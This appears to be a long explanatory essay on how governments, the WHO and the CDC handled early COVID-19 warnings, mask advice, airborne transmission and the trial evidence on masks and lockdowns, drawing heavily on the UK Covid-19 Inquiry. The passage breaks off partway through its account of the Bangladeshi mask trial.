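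There is better evidence that people were penalised for accurate warnings. On 3 January, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues about the new illness. He died of it in February, and Chinese authorities later withdrew the reprimand. In a letter to Messonnier, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2021) wrote that Trump had "reportedly" threatened to fire her, which remains an allegation. She gave a milder account in an interview with the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2021), saying that by mid-March the administration had taken on more public communication, and the CDC abolished her role as spokesperson in a reorganisation. She went back to running her centre and working on vaccines.

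Robert Redfield, the CDC director Trump had appointed, told the subcommittee that for a while the administration approved none of the agency's briefings, whereas previously "whatever we put up got cleared". By then the White House was holding frequent briefings, often with Fauci, so Americans still had official information, but they lost a regular source that spoke separately from the president. The refusals came after the warning of 25 February, so they may help to explain the CDC's silence in the spring, but not the slow start.

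The Independent Panel thought the problem went beyond individuals. In its view, public health officials saw only disadvantages in drawing attention to an outbreak that might spread. A country that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and travel, while waiting another week to report it carries no comparable penalty.

### How a worst case led to waiting

Since at least 2009, British planners have used a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a set of assumptions at the pessimistic end of what might realistically happen. They reason that a country prepared for it will also be prepared for anything milder. In SAGE's version for early 2020, the virus infected 80 per cent of the population in about nine weeks and killed 1 per cent of those infected, which meant around 520,000 extra deaths within three months. The scenario did not hurry anyone, even though, according to Hallett, all four UK governments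 knew the 80 per cent figure.

Birch attributes the late warnings partly to two optimistic assumptions that made it seem safe to wait. The 4 March draft of the scenario put R at the start of the epidemic at 2.4, although a paper in *The Lancet* had estimated 2.7 in January and researchers at Los Alamos had suggested between 4.7 and 6.6 in February. SAGE also expected monitoring to detect an epidemic nine to eleven weeks before its peak.

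SAGE's pessimistic assumptions also gave it reasons to delay. It assumed that no vaccine would arrive in time, that contact tracing would become useless once the virus was widespread, that only half of households would comply with quarantine, and that the country could bear one round of restrictions lasting 13 to 17 weeks. It therefore feared that strict measures in spring would only bring a worse wave in the autumn, and wanted to save the restrictions for the right moment.

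If even one of those assumptions was wrong, early suppression was far better, because it bought time for a vaccine or for working contact tracing. Birch concludes that preparing for the worst case does not automatically prepare a country for milder ones, which may need a different strategy. He wants advisers to consider a wide range of scenarios and tell ministers in which ones they would seriously regret following the advice.

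A defender of SAGE can point to the severe winter wave, when the official death toll rose from 41,650 on 1 September 2020 to 124,288 on 1 March 2021. Birch replies that even this wave left the country well short of herd immunity, so the unsuppressed epidemic allowed under the first plan would have been much larger.

The worst-case scenario revised that summer was flawed because it assumed that ministers would take unspecified measures in mid-September that would stop infections rising. SAGE's modelling sub-group noted that ministers had agreed to this assumption, but the government did not take measures that strong.

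This is the best documented of the proposed causes, but the documents cover only Britain, and mainly the first half of March. Other Western governments were also slow, though they did not have SAGE's scenario.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Hallett summed up the response of all four governments as "too little, too late". She said that by 23 March they had no choice but to lock down, but only because of what they had failed to do earlier. If they had brought in the milder restrictions of 16 March sooner, she said, the lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary.

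Her most quoted finding is that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The figure comes from evidence by Neil Ferguson and a paper by Knock and colleagues, who fitted a model of transmission to English data. They estimated that an earlier lockdown could have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400, so it might have saved as few as about 10,000 lives or more than 30,000. The central estimate is well below the four-fifths reduction that the doubling arithmetic suggests, because that arithmetic covers only infections before the lockdown, and people went on catching the virus afterwards, particularly in care homes.

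The inquiry's wording was more confident in its shorter documents. The main report "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" led to the reduction. The press release, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025), used "modelling shows", and the executive summary said modelling had "established" it. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation told the inquiry that "established" overstated the certainty and could mislead the public.

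The regulator also found that the inquiry had described the wrong comparison. Ferguson confirmed that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the voluntary measures would have started on 9 March. A government that only decided to lock down on 16 March could not have had the full benefit, because it would have missed the week of voluntary measures. In the inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, its secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive, but maintained that Hallett's conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

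Other critics reject the estimate itself. The Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson say the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. A commentator in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns cut COVID deaths by just over 3 per cent on average, and another study in which countries that locked down earlier did not have fewer excess deaths. But the virus reached countries at different times, and governments often acted because their outbreak was already bad, so these comparisons are weak evidence of what locking down a week earlier would have changed in England. They are still a fair reason not to treat 48 per cent as a measurement. The simpler claim, that a week's delay during rapid growth let many more people catch the virus, doesn't depend on the model's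 exact output.

### Who saw it coming

Some experts warned early. On 28 January Scott Gottlieb and Luciana Borio, both former officials of the US drug regulator, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the government should act to prevent an American epidemic. The same day Carter Mecher, a medical adviser at the Department of Veterans Affairs, told a private email group of experts that the outbreak was going to be bad. But the British government's advisory group on respiratory viruses had rated the risk to the UK population "very low" on 13 January, and on 31 January the news site Vox asked on Twitter whether this would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No".

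In *A Failure, But Not of Prediction* (2020), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputes the idea that the first group could forecast and the second couldn't. He points out that nearly everyone whose job is prediction failed to foresee the pandemic. The American stock market was at a record high in mid-February. On 20 February a panel of "superforecasters", people chosen for their record in forecasting tournaments, gave a 3 per cent chance that the world would have more than 200,000 cases a month later, and it did.

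Alexander argues that officials and journalists assumed there would be no pandemic until somebody proved otherwise, when they should have asked what a 10 per cent chance of one would justify. The people who did well often made no confident forecast, but said that a pandemic might happen and that preparing was cheap.

Studies of experts' forecasts mostly support his view. McAndrew and Reich surveyed American disease modellers every week from February 2020. In mid-March, with about 3,500 reported cases, the group expected roughly 20,000 by the end of the month, but the count passed 120,000. Wider testing explained some of the gap. The experts' forecast implied that cases were doubling about every five days, close to SAGE's mistaken estimate. Pooling the experts' answers gave more consistent forecasts than relying on any one expert.

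In April 2020 Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public for four predictions about the end of the year, each with a range they were 75 per cent confident in. The experts badly underestimated the pandemic. On average their ranges contained the true answer for 1.8 of the four questions, when well-calibrated ranges would have contained it for three. Members of the public did worse, including those who scored best on a numeracy test.

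Another problem with praising the early warners is that people remember the ones who were right. Some commentators had also warned of catastrophe over bird flu, Ebola and Zika, so judging them fairly would mean counting those warnings too.

### The case for caution

The WHO had declared five international emergencies before COVID-19, and none had led to worldwide lockdowns. SARS, a related coronavirus, killed about 800 people in 2003 before health workers contained it, so an official who expected something similar in January 2020 had a reasonable precedent. False alarms also do harm. Travel bans hurt the country that reports an outbreak, which gives other countries a reason to hide theirs, and people who have prepared for several disasters that never came may ignore a warning of a real one. Hallett accepts that ministers worked under extreme pressure, at first without good data, and that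 there was often "no right answer".

These are good arguments against closing borders or schools on the evidence available in January. They are weaker arguments against telling people what might be coming, which is all Messonnier did. If the virus had died out, families would have spent an evening planning childcare, and schools would have had a plan for teaching online. She told reporters she hoped they would all look back and feel over-prepared.

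## How official advice on masks and airborne spread changed

On 29 February 2020, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, tweeted "STOP BUYING MASKS!" He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public, and that if health workers could not get masks, patients and communities would be at risk. Five weeks later, the CDC advised Americans to cover their faces in shops.

Officials usually gave several reasons for their advice at once, so the record doesn't clearly support the conclusion many people drew, that officials had been either ignorant or lying. Officials were also slow to accept how the virus spreads, which affected much more than masks.

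### Mask advice from 2020 to 2022

Officials used the word "mask" for three different products. A cloth mask is made of fabric, often at home. A surgical mask is loose and disposable, and is meant mainly to stop the wearer from spraying droplets on other people. A respirator (the American N95 or the European FFP3) seals against the face and filters the air the wearer breathes in. Hospitals were short of surgical masks and respirators.

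| Date | Who | Advice | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2020 | WHO | People without symptoms do not need a medical mask | No evidence of benefit to them; cost; false sense of security |
| 29 February 2020 | US surgeon general | Stop buying masks | "Not effective" for the public; hospitals need them |
| 3 April 2020 | CDC | Wear a cloth covering where it is hard to keep a distance | People without symptoms can spread the virus |
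| 5 June 2020 | WHO | Governments should encourage masks where the virus is widespread and distancing is difficult | Spread before symptoms; new research on fabrics |
| 13 May 2021 | CDC | Vaccinated people can stop wearing masks in most indoor places | Vaccines prevent most infections |
| 27 July 2021 | CDC | Vaccinated people should wear them indoors again where transmission is high | Vaccinated people can spread the Delta variant |
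| 14 January 2022 | CDC | Wear the most protective mask you can; respirators protect best | Better filtering and fit; the shortage is over |
| 25 February 2022 | CDC | Everyone should wear masks indoors only where the local risk to health and hospitals is high | Widespread immunity; the aim is now to prevent severe illness |

### What each reason could justify

Medical masks really were scarce. Shipton reports in *Wales didn't have a single specialist mask in its stockpile* that the UK inquiry later found Wales entered the pandemic without one usable FFP3 respirator in its emergency stockpile. A nurse who spends a shift beside coughing patients gains far more from a respirator than a shopper does, so officials had good reason to keep respirators for hospitals. But the shortage did not justify discouraging people from wearing scarves, and it had no bearing on whether masks work. Taiwan's government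 faced the same problem and rationed masks to two per adult per week from 6 February 2020, without having to tell people that masks didn't work.

The phrase "no evidence" was as ambiguous for masks as it had been for the virus's spread in January. Researchers had done few good studies of healthy people wearing masks in public, and none with this virus, but the research had not shown that masks failed. According to the essay *Science communication and public trust in science*, the WHO insisted in February that masks were unlikely to prevent infection, although there was some evidence that they helped.

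Officials also worried that people wearing masks would touch their faces more often or feel safe enough to stop keeping their distance. Jenny Harries, then one of England's deputy chief medical officers, said in March that a mask could trap the virus. These worries were reasonable, but officials offered little evidence that the harm would outweigh the benefit.

The best reason for changing the advice was that people without symptoms could spread the virus, so masking only those with a cough was not enough. In March, studies of outbreaks in places such as nursing homes showed that this kind of spread was common. The WHO caused confusion on 8 June, three days after changing its own advice, when Maria Van Kerkhove said that spread by people without symptoms appeared to be "very rare". The next day she explained that she had meant people who never develop symptoms, not those who develop them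 later.

The evidence that masks worked had changed much less. In its June guidance the WHO still said that high-quality direct evidence for general mask-wearing was lacking, but it recommended masks anyway. That makes sense under the rule for precautions, because wearing a cloth mask is a small burden. Suppose that masks, if they work, prevent infections that are 50 times as bad as the nuisance of wearing them. Recommending masks is then worthwhile if the chance that they work is above 2 per cent, and officials could have made the same calculation in February.

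The later American changes had separate causes, though each could look to the public like another reversal. In July 2021 the CDC changed its advice in response to new data from an outbreak in Provincetown, Massachusetts. About three quarters of the 469 known cases among state residents were in fully vaccinated people, and tests suggested that infected people carried about as much virus whether or not they were vaccinated. The agency published these data three days after changing its advice, so outsiders could not check its reason until then.

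The February 2022 change depended much more on a value judgment. The CDC stopped basing its mask advice mainly on the number of infections and began to use hospital admissions and capacity as well. The share of counties where it advised everyone to wear a mask indoors immediately fell from more than nine in ten to fewer than four in ten. Infections were also falling, but much more slowly. Officials had made a defensible decision to tolerate more infection now that it was less likely to kill people.

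### Whether Anthony Fauci told a "noble lie"

Critics accuse Fauci of telling a "noble lie", a phrase from Plato's *Republic* for a falsehood that rulers tell for the good of the people. They cite an interview he gave to the financial news site TheStreet on 12 June 2020. The interviewer asked why officials had not told people to wear masks sooner. Fauci replied that N95s and surgical masks had been in very short supply, and that the public health community had wanted to keep them for health workers.

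Critics compare this with Fauci's interview on the television programme *60 Minutes* on 8 March, when he said "there's no reason to be walking around with a mask". He also said that masks did not give the protection people imagined and that wearers kept fiddling with them. If supply was the true reason, the critics argue, these other reasons were a pretext. They can add that on 31 January Fauci had said there was "no doubt" that people without symptoms were spreading the virus, so he already knew the reason the CDC gave in April. They also point to December 2020, when he told the *New York Times* that he had raised his public estimate of the herd immunity threshold partly because polls showed more Americans willing to be vaccinated. That remark concerned a different subject, but it shows that he adjusted a scientific figure with public reaction in mind.

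The essay on science communication makes a milder version of the charge. It says that officials wanted to protect the supply of masks, and that this "not-so-hidden motive" may have led them to tell the public that masks would not protect them, "which was not accurate".

Fauci's defenders have two strong pieces of evidence. The first is the rest of the March interview, in which he said that mass mask-wearing could cause a shortage for the people who really needed masks, and that he was not against people wearing them. The second is a private email of 5 February to Sylvia Burwell, a former US health secretary who had asked him whether to take a mask on a trip. He told her that the typical drugstore mask was not really effective at keeping the virus out, and advised her not to wear one. If he had secretly believed that masks worked, he would have had no reason to mislead her, since one traveller's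 mask would not affect hospital supplies. His January remark relied on a report of a German outbreak that turned out to be wrong about whether the first patient had felt ill.

The charge that Fauci lied is unproven, because it requires showing that he did not believe what he said. The email is the best evidence of what he believed, and it agrees with his public statements. He wrote it a month before the television interview and may have changed his mind in between, but his critics have not pointed to a document showing that he did.

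The evidence better supports a lesser charge. Officials recommended reserving scarce masks for hospitals, but defended that recommendation with a factual claim, that masks did little for the public, for which they had weak evidence. Adams did this most plainly, putting the recommendation and the claim in one message. The essay suggests that officials could honestly have said they were not confident how much protection cloth masks gave, but that wearing one was probably better than nothing. It concedes that this might not have stopped people from buying N95s, and notes that governments could also restrict sales.

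### The five-micrometre boundary

The argument about masks depended partly on the size of the particles that carry the virus. In March 2020 the first version of the UK's hospital guidance on COVID-19 defined aerosols as particles smaller than five micrometres (five thousandths of a millimetre). It classed larger particles as droplets and put the area of risk at about one metre around the patient. The WHO used the same five-micrometre boundary.

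The physics behind the boundary goes back to William Firth Wells, an American engineer who studied exhaled particles in the 1930s. He worked out that large droplets falling from about two metres reach the floor before they dry, while small ones dry first and leave a light residue that floats. He put the dividing line at 100 micrometres, as both *The ventilation of buildings and other mitigating measures for COVID-19* and *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* point out. A particle 100 micrometres wide has 8,000 times the volume and mass of one five micrometres wide.

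*How did we get here* (Randall et al., 2021) traces how five micrometres replaced a larger figure as the cutoff for airborne particles. In 1951 Alexander Langmuir, the chief epidemiologist at the agency that became the CDC, gave a lecture to prepare public health students for biological warfare. He thought Wells had failed to show that diseases commonly spread through the air in nature, but he accepted the physics. He noted that the nose and upper airways remove almost all particles larger than five micrometres, while smaller ones can reach the depths of the lungs. This matters for tuberculosis, which takes hold deep in the lung. Over the following decades, writers confused the size of particles that reach the deep lung with the size of particles that stay in the air, and used five micrometres for both.

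The mistake had large consequences because people exhale many particles between 5 and 100 micrometres. According to *What were the historical reasons*, particles under about 30 micrometres can stay in the air for more than a minute, and those between 30 and 100 are mostly inhaled by people standing close. Only droplets larger than about 300 micrometres can cross the gap between two people talking and land on a face. Several of the paper's authors had pressed the WHO to accept airborne spread, so they are a party to the dispute, but others can check the physics behind the cut-off.

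Some official documents contained this contradiction. One, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), gives the WHO's five-micrometre boundary between aerosols and droplets, but adds that droplets of five to ten micrometres can stay in the air beyond two metres and may get past a surgical mask.

### "COVID-19 is NOT airborne"

On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted on social media, as a "fact", that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". It said that the virus spread mainly through droplets too heavy to hang in the air, and that people should keep a metre apart and wash their hands. In a scientific brief around the same time, it cited an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases in which nobody had reported airborne transmission. But investigators who trace only close contacts will seldom learn of infections among other people.

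The WHO had better arguments than that one for doubting that the virus spread mainly through the air. Most known infections were between people who had been close together. Measles, which everyone agrees is airborne, infects 12 to 18 people per case in a population without immunity, while early estimates for COVID-19 were mostly between two and three. Three Boston infection specialists, Klompas, Baker and Rhee, argued in July 2020 that rates this low did not fit with aerosols being the main route. Finding the virus's genetic material in hospital air did not show that the air could infect anyone. A statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) disputes the argument about micrometres altogether, saying that particle size is not a helpful measure because spread through the air depends on many environmental factors.

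Aerosol scientists had answers to most of this. Exhaled aerosol, like cigarette smoke, is thickest near its source, so both theories predict infection at close range. A low average is also consistent with a few events at which one person infects dozens. No one had proved the droplet route to the standard the WHO was asking for the airborne route. By the end of 2021 Klompas was writing with Donald Milton, a leading proponent of airborne spread, about the importance of aerosols.

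The day after the WHO's post, the *Los Angeles Times* reported on an outbreak in a choir in Skagit Valley, Washington. On 10 March, 61 singers had rehearsed for two and a half hours, one of them with what seemed to be a cold. Local health officials counted 52 others who fell ill, of whom 32 tested positive and 20 were probable cases. Two people died. The singers had brought hand sanitiser and avoided hugs. The officials thought that sitting close together had helped the virus spread and that singing had made it worse. A team led by the engineer Shelly Miller concluded that neither surfaces nor falling droplets could explain most of the cases.

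The choir outbreak became the best-known evidence for airborne spread, but it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Miller's team assumed that inhaled aerosol had caused the outbreak and calculated from that how much virus the sick singer must have released. In 2023 Axon, Dingwall and colleagues compared the dates on which the singers fell ill with the virus's usual incubation period, and concluded that it was extremely unlikely that everyone had caught it from one person that evening. Other cases are harder to explain without airborne spread. In a New Zealand quarantine hotel in 2021, cameras showed that a traveller who caught the virus had only one apparent exposure to an infected guest, when both opened their doors for a few seconds across a corridor from each other.

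### The appeal of July 2020 and the WHO's changes of wording

In early April 2020 Lidia Morawska, an Australian aerosol physicist, led a group of experts who asked the WHO, without success, to take airborne spread seriously. On 6 July she and Donald Milton published *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, with the support of 239 scientists. They did not dismiss droplet spread, and they endorsed handwashing and distancing, but they said these measures were not enough. They asked for further steps that were mostly cheap compared with closing schools: better ventilation with less recirculated air, filters and germicidal lights, and an end to overcrowding on public transport and in public buildings.

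The WHO then changed its position gradually. On 9 July 2020 it acknowledged that it could not rule out aerosol spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. In December 2020 it said such spread could happen in specific settings, particularly where infected people spent long periods indoors with others, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). In April 2021 it listed inhalation as one of the ordinary ways to catch the virus at close range. In December 2021, 21 months after denying that the virus was airborne, it used the word "airborne" on its public information page. Soumya Swaminathan, its chief scientist for most of the pandemic, said in 2022 that she regretted not having called the virus airborne much earlier.

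The CDC also wavered. In September 2020 it posted a page that named aerosols among the main ways the virus spreads, then withdrew it three days later, saying it was a draft posted by mistake. According to the document published by the inquiry, the CDC's later position was that airborne transmission might be possible "under special circumstances", meaning enclosed spaces with poor ventilation, long exposure, and people exercising, singing or shouting. Many pubs, gyms and classrooms meet this description in winter.

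The dispute arose partly because the two sides used "airborne" differently. Many hospital specialists used it for diseases like measles, which can infect people across a building and calls for isolation rooms, while physicists meant that the virus was in the air people breathed. In April 2024 the WHO and several national disease agencies published new terms meant to end the confusion. These drop the five-micrometre boundary, call the particles "infectious respiratory particles" whatever their size, and distinguish between breathing them in and having them land on the eyes, nose or mouth. The WHO added that the new wording did not mean hospitals must take full airborne precautions against every disease spread by these particles, so the argument over respirators continued.

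### How ventilation changes the risk

If people catch the virus by breathing shared air, the risk can be estimated with the Wells–Riley equation. Richard Riley, who had been a student of Wells, and two colleagues published it in 1978 after studying measles in an American school:

*P* = 1 − exp(−*Iqpt*/*Q*)

*P* is the probability that a person in the room becomes infected. *I* is the number of infectious people there, and *q* is the rate at which each of them gives off "quanta", or units of infectious dose. *p* is the volume of air a person breathes each hour, *t* is the number of hours they stay, and *Q* is the volume of fresh air entering the room each hour.

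The infectious people release *Iq* quanta an hour into *Q* cubic metres of fresh air, so each cubic metre holds *Iq*/*Q* quanta. A person who breathes *pt* cubic metres therefore inhales *Iqpt*/*Q* quanta on average. Doses vary randomly, and the chance of inhaling no quanta is exp(−*Iqpt*/*Q*). Anyone who inhales at least one becomes infected. When the average dose is one quantum, the chance of infection is 63 per cent.

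If one infectious person in a classroom gives off 50 quanta an hour, and people there breathe half a cubic metre of air an hour and stay for two hours, then *Iqpt* is 1 × 50 × 0.5 × 2, or 50.

- With 100 cubic metres of fresh air an hour, *P* = 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39 per cent.
- With 500 cubic metres an hour, *P* = 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 10 per cent.

Of 30 people who could catch the virus, about 12 would be infected in the stuffy room and about 3 with better ventilation. In a room of 200 cubic metres, that improvement means replacing the air two and a half times an hour instead of once every two hours, which open windows can often achieve. If everyone in the stuffy room wore a respirator that removed 90 per cent of the particles they would have inhaled, the risk of infection would fall from 39 to about 5 per cent.

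The equation treats the air as evenly mixed, so it ignores distance and underestimates the risk to someone close to the infectious person. It also leaves out the time the virus takes to build up in a room and to decay. The most uncertain term is *q*, which researchers mostly estimate by working backwards from outbreaks and which may vary enormously between people. If one singer infected 52 of the other 60 in Skagit Valley, then *Iqpt*/*Q* was about 2, so the average singer inhaled about two quanta. If some of the 52 caught the virus elsewhere, the figure was lower. The equation is better at comparing two ways of using the same room than at predicting how many people will fall ill.

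### The advice that depended on the answer

Governments based much of their 2020 advice on the view that large droplets carry most infections. On that view, people two metres apart would be fairly safe, however long they stayed and however stuffy the room was. Plastic screens and cleaning would help, and a surgical mask would stop most of the droplets. Restaurants spaced out their tables, shops put up screens, and schools spent time and money disinfecting desks. In April 2021 the CDC estimated that touching a contaminated surface carried less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of infection.

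If aerosols carry most infections, keeping two metres apart helps but does not make a long meeting safe. The length of exposure and the supply of fresh air matter a great deal, screens can increase the risk by blocking airflow, and a loose mask lets in unfiltered air through the gaps. Outdoors is far safer than indoors, so closing parks and beaches made little sense unless they were packed.

Some advice was sound whether the virus spread mainly through droplets or through aerosols. In March 2020 Japan's expert panel told people to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close conversation, later promoted as the "three Cs". The panel could give this advice before the WHO had decided how the virus spread, and people would have lost little by following it if the aerosol theory had been wrong.

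### Hospital guidance and the UK inquiry

The dispute had the most serious consequences in hospitals. British guidance told staff to wear a surgical mask for ordinary care of COVID-19 patients and a respirator mainly for "aerosol-generating procedures" such as inserting a breathing tube. CATA (2026), an alliance of health workers' organisations that campaigned for respirators, argues that breathing, talking and coughing produce more aerosol than those procedures. If so, a nurse washing a coughing patient needed a respirator as much as an anaesthetist inserting a tube did.

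British guidance already used the same definitions of droplet and aerosol before the pandemic, so the respirator shortage cannot explain where those definitions came from. It may help to explain why officials kept them, because accepting airborne spread would have meant finding huge numbers of respirators during the shortage.

Barry Jones, who chaired CATA, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that SAGE's own environmental modelling group had advised on 14 April 2020 that aerosols were a likely route and that the boundary between aerosols and droplets was 100 micrometres. He said that this advice was ignored, as were Public Health England's later calls for wider use of respirators. Jones was a campaigner, and those responsible for the guidance might say they disagreed with the advice rather than ignored it.

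Changes to the rules did not always make them clearer. An earlier version of the guidance for the four UK nations required respirators for infections spread "wholly" by the airborne route, which excluded COVID-19 because nobody thought it spread only that way. The committee that wrote the guidance then deleted "wholly". According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), many readers concluded that staff should now wear respirators with all COVID-19 patients. They could not check this against the guidance because it no longer explained how the virus spread.

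The inquiry commissioned two expert reports. *An expert report on the physical sciences underpinning Covid-19 transmission* (Beggs, 2024) covered the physics, and *Infection prevention and control* (Shin, Gould and Warne, 2024) covered clinical practice. Jones complained that the group that wrote the guidance during the pandemic had included too few disciplines.

Hallett largely accepted the criticism in her report on healthcare, published on 19 March 2026. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary* calls the initial guidance "flawed" because it assumed that contact spread the virus and did not properly consider how far the virus also spread through the air. In her statement on the publication of the *Module 3 Report*, Hallett said that "fundamental flaws" in the approach had put patients and health workers at risk. CATA claims that the full report vindicates its view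 that the airborne route is dominant. The summary makes the more cautious claim that the virus spread through the air as well as by contact, without saying which route was dominant.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* recommends that, in a future pandemic, the body that writes hospital guidance should include experts in how viruses spread as well as clinicians, and should explain the reasons for its precautions. It would also have to allow for every plausible route of transmission until there was enough evidence to rule one out, which would reverse the burden of proof. The Independent Panel had made much the same argument about how possible spread between people was handled in January 2020.

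The new default has drawbacks. Respirators are uncomfortable over a long shift, each staff member needs a fit test, and a country that assumes airborne spread from the first day needs enough respirators in stock. Hallett therefore also recommends more fit testers. Officials still disagree about how much extra protection respirators give. CATA objects to evidence from Susan Hopkins, now chief executive of the UK Health Security Agency, that FFP3 respirators are no more effective than surgical masks. Laboratory evidence supports CATA's position, but the results of hospital trials have been much less clear.

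## Why trials and laboratory studies disagreed about masks and lockdowns

In laboratory tests, the material in a surgical mask catches most small particles. But when researchers gave surgical masks to the public and counted infections, the benefit looked small, or too small to detect. Some experts then told people that masks work and others said they don't, both citing science.

Estimates for lockdowns were even further apart. One team estimated that the measures of spring 2020 saved about three million lives in eleven European countries. Another put the average reduction in deaths at about 3 per cent. In both disputes, researchers often measured different things and disagreed about how much to trust evidence that did not come from trials.

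### The evidence hierarchy and its critics

A randomised controlled trial (RCT) assigns people or groups to a measure by chance and compares the outcomes. Without random assignment, people who wear masks may differ from people who don't in ways that affect their risk. *Social Distancing, Mask Use, and Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus* found that people in a Brazilian city who reported wearing masks when out had an 87 per cent lower risk of infection. In Norway, *Association between face mask use and risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Elgersma, Fretheim and colleagues, 2023) found that people who nearly always wore masks reported 40 per cent more COVID-19 than people who almost never did. Elgersma and colleagues thought this was probably due to other differences between the groups, a problem called confounding, and did not conclude that masks cause infection. People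 who ride crowded buses, for example, may wear masks more and catch the virus more.

An evidence hierarchy ranks types of study by how well they guard against error, usually with trials and reviews of trials at the top. Evidence-based medicine, a movement that urges doctors to rely on tested treatments instead of habit or authority, made these rankings standard. One widely used system, GRADE, rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from trials normally starts at high, and evidence from observational studies at low.

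Hydroxychloroquine is a good reason to be strict about evidence. The malaria drug blocked the virus in laboratory cells, and some early patients seemed to do well on it. Leading scientists told doctors to wait for trials, which found no benefit. Matthews (2021), in *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19*, asks why those scientists did not show the same restraint about masks. *Reevaluating Mask Effectiveness* adds that drug regulators trust observational studies only when the effects are large or dramatic.

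The rival view is that researchers should weigh evidence about mechanisms, observational studies and trials together. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the evidence on non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), which are measures against spread other than drugs and vaccines. Its report, *COVID-19: examining the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2023), warns that judging NPIs as if they were drugs can lead people to claim that, without trials, there is no evidence and so no reason to act.

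Knowing the mechanism also helps to show what a trial tested. *Mechanisms Matter* discusses a Beijing trial from the 2009–2010 flu season in which hospital staff wore surgical masks for the whole shift, N95 respirators for the whole shift, or N95s only during procedures thought to release aerosol. If patients also release aerosol when they breathe and talk, the last group went without a respirator for much of its exposure, and a reviewer who counts that group as respirator wearers will underestimate how much respirators protect.

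The weakness of this approach is that reviewers have no agreed way to weigh the evidence. Hydroxychloroquine also had a proposed mechanism and some encouraging observations, and a reviewer who already favours a policy can usually find both.

### The precautionary argument for masks

In April 2020 Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, and four colleagues argued in the *BMJ* that the public should wear masks without waiting for proof that they worked. The virus was killing people and spreading fast, partly through people who felt well, and a mouth covering would plausibly catch some of what they breathed out. Earlier trials had mostly tested whether masks protect the wearer, and against other viruses, so they provided little evidence on whether masks would stop wearers from spreading this one. Greenhalgh and her colleagues also argued that people would lose little by wearing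 masks that turned out to be useless.

The precautionary argument for masks was that a modest chance of benefit is enough to justify a measure with few drawbacks. Graham Martin, Esmée Hanna and Robert Dingwall replied in the BMJ that covering the faces of a whole population is a complicated social change whose effects nobody can fully predict. Caution might therefore equally be a reason not to recommend masks.

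Their reply is stronger against a legal mandate than against advice. A mandate needs enforcement, and masks make life harder for deaf people who read lips. The fear that mask-wearers would stop keeping their distance has found little support. In the Bangladeshi trial described below, people kept their distance slightly more often in the villages where staff promoted masks.

### The Danish trial and statistical power

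In spring 2020 fewer than 5 per cent of Danes wore masks outside hospitals. *Effectiveness of Adding a Mask Recommendation to Other Public Health Measures* (Bundgaard, Bundgaard and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial, now known as DANMASK-19, that recruited 6,024 adults who spent at least three hours a day outside the home among other people. The researchers sent half of them 50 surgical masks each and told them to wear one whenever they were out among others for the next month. The other half received no mask advice.

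Of the 4,862 people who finished, 42 in the mask group (1.8 per cent) and 53 in the other group (2.1 per cent) caught the virus. The odds ratio was 0.82, which means the mask group's risk was about 82 per cent of the other group's, since infections were so rare. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 0.54 to 1.23. Masks might therefore have cut the wearer's risk by as much as 46 per cent or raised it by as much as 23 per cent.

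Newspapers could truthfully report that the trial had found no statistically significant effect, meaning that chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. But failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Bundgaard and colleagues planned for 80 per cent power to detect a halving of risk, from 2 to 1 per cent, which required about 4,600 people.

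If masks instead cut the wearer's risk by a fifth, from 2 per cent to 1.6 per cent, a trial with about 2,400 people in each group would have had less than a one in five chance of producing a significant result. The researchers would have needed about 35,000 people to reach 80 per cent power. Matthews calls the trial "well-powered", which is true only for large effects.

The full benefit of even a perfect mask would have been hard to detect in this trial. In an earlier check, the home antibody test had wrongly flagged about 1 in 200 uninfected people, so as many as a dozen of the infections recorded in each group may have been false positives. Errors that affect both groups equally hide part of any real difference. Only 46 per cent of the mask group said they had worn the masks exactly as told, although another 47 per cent said they mostly had.

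The American College of Physicians, which publishes the journal, fairly summarized the trial as ruling out a large protective effect, weakly supporting a smaller one and leaving open the possibility of no effect. According to Medical Xpress (2020), the journal's editors went further, saying that masks probably protect the wearer less than they protect others. That may be right, but the trial could not measure protection of others because almost nobody around the participants wore a mask.

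### The Bangladeshi villages

Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, could measure both kinds of protection together because they randomised whole villages. They paired 600 villages in rural Bangladesh, with 342,183 adults, and randomly chose one village in each pair to get the programme. Staff gave out free masks, promoted them at mosques and markets, and stopped people in the street to remind them to wear one. Of the people observed, 13.3 per cent wore a mask properly in villages without the programme, compared with 42.3 per cent in villages with it.

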